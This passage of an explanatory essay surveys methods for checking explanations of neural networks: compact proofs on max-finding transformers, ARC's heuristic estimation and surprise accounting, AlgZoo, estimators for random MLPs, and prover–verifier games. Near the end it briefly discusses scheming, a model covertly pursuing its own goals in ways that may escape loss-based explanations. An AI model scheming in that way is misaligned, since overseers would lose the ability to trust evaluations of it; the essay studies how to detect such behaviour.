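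The checker therefore only needs to test inputs with at most three different numbers. There are 87,360 ways to choose the largest number, the last one and a third that is smaller than the largest. The proof takes about four million times fewer operations than enumeration and shows that accuracy is at least 95.3% on average across the models. The gap of 4.6 points arises mostly because, when the model fails on a tested input, the proof has to count every input that relies on it as wrong, even if the model gets many of them right.

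Shorter proofs use more of the mechanism. For example, since small numbers get little attention, the checker can group all numbers well below the largest and assume the worst output that any of them could cause.

| Proof | Operations | Average proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Enumeration | $2^{47}$ | 99.92% |
| At most three different numbers | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
| Small numbers grouped together | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |
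| Also approximating attention by its dependence on size | $2^{22}$ | 67.5% |
| The same, with a cruder bound on the approximation error | $2^{22}$ | 28.4% |

The approximation in the last two rows avoids some matrix multiplications that become expensive in larger models, but it saved nothing at this size.

The 70.2% bound falls to 34.9% without a trick for combining worst cases. Suppose two parts of the model contribute to its margin for the right answer, and both depend on the same number. If the number is small, the contributions are 0 and 10, and if it is large, they are 10 and 0. The margin is always 10, but a checker that takes the worst case for each part separately gets 0. The trick moves the number's average effect from one part to the other before taking the worst cases, which recovers the 10. So a weak bound can come from a poor proof as well as from a poor explanation.

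### Why small errors accumulate

In the previous section's terms, a compact proof patches everything the explanation leaves out with the values that would hurt the model most. Experiments are less strict. When Gross and colleagues set the part of the attention scores that depends on position to zero, average accuracy hardly changed (from 99.92% to 99.93%). This is good evidence that the part is unimportant, but a proof must still allow for its worst possible effect.

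A worst-case error bound becomes looser when calculations follow one another. Suppose the error in each entry of a matrix product is the sum of 32 terms of equal size with unrelated signs. The sum is typically $\sqrt{32}$, or about 5.7, times the size of one term, but a worst-case bound must allow for 32 times. After three such multiplications, the bound is about 181 times the typical error.

Gross and colleagues had this problem with the attention scores, which come from a product of several matrices. Approximating the product as a whole left a small error. But when they approximated each matrix separately and assumed the worst combination of errors, the bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the accuracy guarantee worthless. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up in a real network.

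The tightness of the bound is still some evidence of faithfulness. Across the 151 models, proofs of similar length tended to give tighter bounds when the explanation that attention depends only on size fitted the model better. For the type of proof with the clearest trend, the quality of this fit accounted for 41% of the variation in the bounds.

The theorems are about accuracy, but the same template can cover a rationale. If we fix the first number at 60, draw the others uniformly, and count an output as correct when it is 60, then a lower bound on this "accuracy" is a proven δ for the rationale "the first number is 60". For a perfect maximum-finder, the true accuracy is $(61/64)^3$, or about 87%, because each of the other three numbers must be 60 or less. Gross and colleagues did not prove claims about rationales.

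*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats compact proofs as a way to grade any explanation of a model's mechanism. A verifier takes the weights and the explanation and returns a worst-case bound. But nobody appears to have done this for a large language model. Gross and colleagues repeated their tests on 604 more models with inputs of other lengths, but all their transformers have one layer and lack the feed-forward and normalisation layers of a language model. They also couldn't find a much shorter proof for the copying step, which they partly attribute to not understanding how the network copies.

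### Estimates without proof

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work on compact proofs, doubts that such proofs can scale. *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, by ARC, argues that provable guarantees are unworkable for large networks because a proof has to allow for every way that the parts might interact, including by accident. ARC's alternative is to assume that the parts don't interact unless someone has identified an interaction.

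Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, call this default the *presumption of independence*. If we know nothing about how two quantities are related, we estimate

$$\mathbb E[XY]\approx\mathbb E[X]\,\mathbb E[Y],$$

and revise the estimate if we find a relationship.

Suppose we want the probability that the toy classifier outputs 1 on a uniformly drawn input. Program A computes $(x_1\wedge x_2)\vee x_3$. Since $x_1\wedge x_2$ is 1 with probability 1/4 and $x_3$ with probability 1/2, the estimate is $1-\frac34\cdot\frac12=0.625$, which is exact. Program B computes $(x_1\vee x_3)\wedge(x_2\vee x_3)$. Each bracket is 1 with probability 3/4, so the first estimate is $\frac34\cdot\frac34=0.5625$. This is too low because both brackets contain $x_3$ and so tend to be 1 together. Accounting for this adds 0.0625 and gives the correct value. The two programs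 therefore need different explanations, even though their outputs are the same.

An estimate of this kind can also be badly wrong. Christiano and colleagues consider how often $x$ and $x+2$ are both prime. A random number up to $N$ is prime with probability roughly $1/\ln N$, so the presumption of independence gives $1/(\ln N)^2$ for both being prime. With the known corrections, the estimate rises by about 30% and agrees with experimental data, although nobody has proved it. But the same argument gives $1/(\ln N)^2$ for $x$ and $x+1$, which are never both prime after 2 and 3 because one of them is always even.

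Christiano and colleagues want a *heuristic estimator*, a program that takes a quantity and a set of arguments about it and always returns a best guess. A proof verifier, by contrast, returns a verdict only if it receives a valid proof. They list six properties the estimator should have. For example, its estimate of a sum should equal the sum of its estimates of the terms. They knew of no estimator with all six. They don't require every valid argument to improve the estimate. If two overlooked correlations cancel out, for example, correcting for only one makes the estimate worse.

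### Measuring an explanation in bits

ARC measures how much an explanation accounts for with *surprise accounting*. The surprise of an event with probability $p$ is $\log_2(1/p)$ bits, so an event with probability one half has a surprise of one bit. The total is

$$\text{total surprise}=\text{surprise of the explanation}+\text{surprise of the behaviour given the explanation}.$$

The first term counts the coincidences the explanation relies on, and the second counts what it leaves unexplained. A good explanation has a small total.

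The Alignment Research Center's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight binary inputs. It looks random but outputs 1 on all 256 input combinations. With no explanation, each output is as surprising as a fair coin landing heads, which is 1 bit, so the total surprise is 256 bits.

| Explanation | Bits for the explanation | Bits for the behaviour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
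| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also, the NOT gates in the two halves follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also, each AND in one half matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

An OR gate outputs 1 for three of its four input combinations, so the second explanation lowers the surprise of each output from 1 bit to 0.415 bits. The last explanation is complete because the patterns make one half of the circuit the exact negation of the other, so one of the two halves always outputs 1.

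In this example the best explanation is also a proof, but the partial explanations in the second and third rows get credit even though they prove nothing. The count also depends on an arbitrary choice of which alternatives to consider. Noticing that the last gate is an OR takes one bit because the only alternative considered is an AND. It would take four bits if the gate could have been any of the 16 possible functions of two inputs.

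The Alignment Research Center (ARC) says we fully understand a model when the total surprise in our explanation is no greater than the number of bits of optimisation that went into selecting the model. *AlgZoo* applies this standard to tiny recurrent networks that read a list of numbers one at a time and output the position of the second-largest. The simplest has ten parameters, reads two numbers and makes a mistake about once in 13,000 inputs. The researchers predicted this error rate from the weights with a handful of calculations, whereas sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs. Their explanation has about 40 bits of surprise, mostly because two pairs of coefficients happen to be equal to within one part in 2,048. They think training may have needed about that much optimisation to bring the coefficients so close, so they are fairly comfortable calling this a full understanding.

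They more or less understand a 32-parameter network too, but not one with 432 parameters that reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. They worked out that five of its 16 neurons keep track of the largest number so far, sometimes leaving one number out. They also built a larger network by hand on this principle, with an accuracy of 99%. But they couldn't turn the account into a good estimate of the trained network's accuracy, whereas sampling typically estimates it to within 0.2 percentage points after 10,000 runs. A true description of some components can thus fail this test because it doesn't cover enough of the network.

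### Competing with sampling

For practical purposes ARC now compares its estimates with random sampling. In Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling*, it conjectures that every network has a short explanation with which an estimator can do at least as well as sampling in the same computing time. Let $M_\theta(c,x)$ be the output of a network with weights $\theta$, where $c$ is a context and $x$ is a random input. Given an explanation $\pi$, the estimator $G$ should satisfy

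$$\mathbb E_c\Big[\big(G(\theta,\pi,c,\varepsilon)-\mathbb E_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big)^2\Big]\ \le\ \varepsilon^2\,\mathbb E_c\big[\operatorname{Var}_x M_\theta(c,x)\big]$$

in about the time of $1/\varepsilon^2$ runs of the network. The right-hand side is the average squared error of sampling with that many runs. The context is there to prevent cheating. Without it, the explanation could simply state the network's average output, and the estimator could repeat it. With many random contexts, a short explanation can't list all the answers, so it has to describe something general about the network. This is the same reason for testing explanations on unseen inputs.

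The estimate also has to be *mechanistic*. ARC has no formal definition of this, but roughly it means that the estimate must never rely on untested inputs behaving like the tested ones. Suppose a network reads 20 bits, the initial estimate of its average output is 0, and 100 test inputs all give 1. Sampling would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic estimator would return $100/2^{20}$, or about 0.0001, because the tests cover only those 100 inputs. If the network in fact always outputs 1, the estimator needs an explanation of why in order to return 1 without testing every input.

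The clearest success so far is with random networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimate the average output of a feed-forward network with random weights when its inputs follow a normal distribution. They calculate an approximate distribution of the activations at each layer from the distribution at the layer before, without running any inputs through the network.

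For example, take two ReLU neurons whose inputs are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Each neuron's output has a mean of 0.399 and a variance of 0.341. The next layer subtracts one output from the other and applies another ReLU. The difference has a mean of 0 and a variance of 0.682. If we treat it as normally distributed, we estimate the mean of the final output as $0.399\sqrt{0.682}$, or 0.329. The true mean is 0.282, because the difference is often exactly 0, unlike a normal variable. Wu and colleagues correct for such deviations with *cumulants*, a series of statistics that starts with the mean and the variance. In a wide network, each neuron adds up the outputs of many others, which makes the distributions closer to normal and the estimates more accurate.

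Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* proves that, for a fixed number of layers and small enough errors, its best algorithm is faster than sampling by a factor proportional to the network's width. The proof assumes polynomial activation functions, but the paper also reports tests on ReLU networks with 256 neurons per layer. For the same number of arithmetic operations, the best versions had about a thousandth of the mean squared error of sampling with two hidden layers, and between a tenth and a hundredth with four. With eight layers, the versions that tracked cumulants up to the fourth order began to do worse than sampling. The algorithms also often took longer to run than sampling, which the paper attributes to a lack of effort to optimise them for the hardware.

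The advantage is greatest for rare events, which ordinary samples usually miss. The algorithm estimated probabilities of around two in a million with a relative error below 30%, using about as many operations as 5,695 runs of the network.

The current method doesn't work for trained networks. In a random network, high-order cumulants are small enough to ignore, but training can make particular ones important. ARC hopes to use an explanation to choose which ones the estimator tracks. By late 2025, it had made partial progress on networks with a single wide hidden layer, in which only the second set of weights was trained.

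### What is lost without a proof

A proven bound holds however the parts of the network interact, whereas a heuristic estimate can be wrong by any amount if the explanation misses something. The Alignment Research Center gives the example of a network that causes a catastrophe only if three conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is $10^{-18}$. The estimator can calculate this from roughly three million samples, while direct sampling would take about $10^{18}$. But this estimate assumes independence. If the three conditions always occur together, the true probability is one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate.

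However, estimates are usually closer to the truth than worst-case bounds. ARC made a heuristic estimate of the maximum-finding transformers' accuracy, using an argument similar to the 95.3% proof but approximating the errors instead of bounding them. The estimate was much closer to the true accuracy than the proven bounds were.

ARC also does not require the estimator to verify the explanation. In the version it considers most practical, one algorithm trains the network while a second tracks the training and builds the explanation, which the estimator uses without checking. The estimator's accuracy would be guaranteed on average over the random choices made in training. The explanation could be as large as the network and as hard to read. This approach might suit a developer who controls the training, but an outside auditor would have to trust the developer's record of it.

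An explanation may also cover the wrong things. In *AlgZoo*, an explanation of a trained model amounts to an estimate of its average loss. A commenter on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* doubts that a search for such explanations would reliably cover *scheming*, in which a model covertly pursues its own goals, because scheming may have no effect on the model's measured performance. This objection seems strong, because an explanation could account for nearly all of a model's average loss and still leave out the rare behaviour that someone wanted to rule out.

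These methods are also far from working on large language models. ARC's closest results are probably Wu and Hilton's estimates of rare outputs in small transformers. According to *Low probability estimation*, the team has since moved to theoretical work on simpler networks. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, an ARC researcher writes that ARC doesn't have a single non-trivial, fully understood example of how to find the structure in a trained network and use it in an estimate.

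Another problem, he adds, is that nobody can deduce from a model's weights how often users will ask for help with homework, so the distribution of real inputs has to come from samples. He thinks sampling is acceptable here because nothing has shaped users' requests to look good to testers, as training may have done to the network.

### Provers and verifiers

Prover–verifier games require much less of the checker. A *prover* selects a few features of an input, and a *verifier* classifies the input from those features alone. The selected features are the explanation. To test it, an opponent tries to mislead the verifier by selecting other features.

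*Neural Concept Verifier* (Turan, Asadulla and colleagues, 2025) uses three networks, called Merlin, Morgana and Arthur. A separate pretrained model first converts an image into numbers that represent concepts. Merlin selects a fixed number of concepts that should help Arthur classify the image, and Morgana selects the same number to mislead Arthur. Arthur receives one of the selections, without any indication of which network made it, and either outputs a class or abstains.

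If $S$ is Merlin's selection, $\hat S$ is Morgana's, $A$ is Arthur's answer and $y$ is the correct class, then

$$\text{completeness}=\Pr[A(S)=y],\qquad \text{soundness}=\Pr[A(\hat S)\in\{y,\text{decline}\}].$$

Arthur has to do well on both completeness and soundness. Suppose every photograph contains both sky and grass, and Merlin shows the sky if the right answer is "savannah" and the grass if it is "desert". Arthur can learn this code and always be right, so completeness is 100%, although neither the sky nor the grass distinguishes the classes. If Morgana then shows him the sky in every desert photograph and the grass in every savannah photograph, Arthur answers wrongly every time and soundness falls to 0.

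Both numbers are averages over images, so a tester can estimate them from a random sample. Turan and colleagues use them to derive a bound on *precision*, the probability that another image with the same selected concepts belongs to the same class. Precision resembles the consistency measure of Dasgupta and colleagues but uses the correct class instead of the model's output. The bound also implies a minimum amount of information that the selected concepts provide about the class. For example, if a class contains half the images and precision is 95%, the concepts provide on average at least 0.71 of the 1 bit needed to say whether an image belongs to it.

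The bound on precision relies on two assumptions that, as Turan and colleagues acknowledge, one can't generally check from data. The first is that Morgana is good enough at her task compared with Merlin, since a high soundness score means little if Morgana is weak. When there are few concepts, the tester can replace Morgana with an exhaustive search. For example, there are only 1,140 ways to select three concepts out of 20, so the tester can try all of them on Arthur for each image.

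The second assumption limits how unevenly the concepts are spread between classes. Suppose there are 100 savannah and 100 desert photographs. Each savannah contains a different one of 100 marks, and one desert contains all 100. Merlin can show the mark in each savannah, and Morgana can mislead Arthur only on that one desert, so both scores can be close to 100%. But each mark appears in one savannah and one desert, so a mark on its own is no evidence of the class.

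Turan and colleagues therefore use the theory to motivate their definition of faithfulness and don't measure the bound in their experiments. They report that their system classified complex images better than earlier pixel-based games and standard concept-based models, and that it relied less on misleading shortcuts in the training data.

Even high precision wouldn't show that the selected concepts cause anything. If every photograph of a husky in the data contains snow, "snow" can be a complete and sound reason for the answer "husky". The explanation would be faithful to Arthur, because Arthur would be using the snow, but it wouldn't explain what makes a dog a husky.

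The selection can also fail strict sufficiency for the system as a whole. Arthur's answer can't depend on concepts he doesn't see, but Merlin sees every concept. If an unselected concept changes, Merlin may select different ones, and Arthur may then give a different answer. A tester evaluating the whole system therefore has to run Merlin again on each changed input.

The method requires training a new classifier, so it can't explain a language model already in use. Turan and colleagues mention that Kirchner and colleagues (2024) applied a similar game to large language models. That game was meant to make the models' written answers more legible, not to identify the parts of a prompt that determined an answer.
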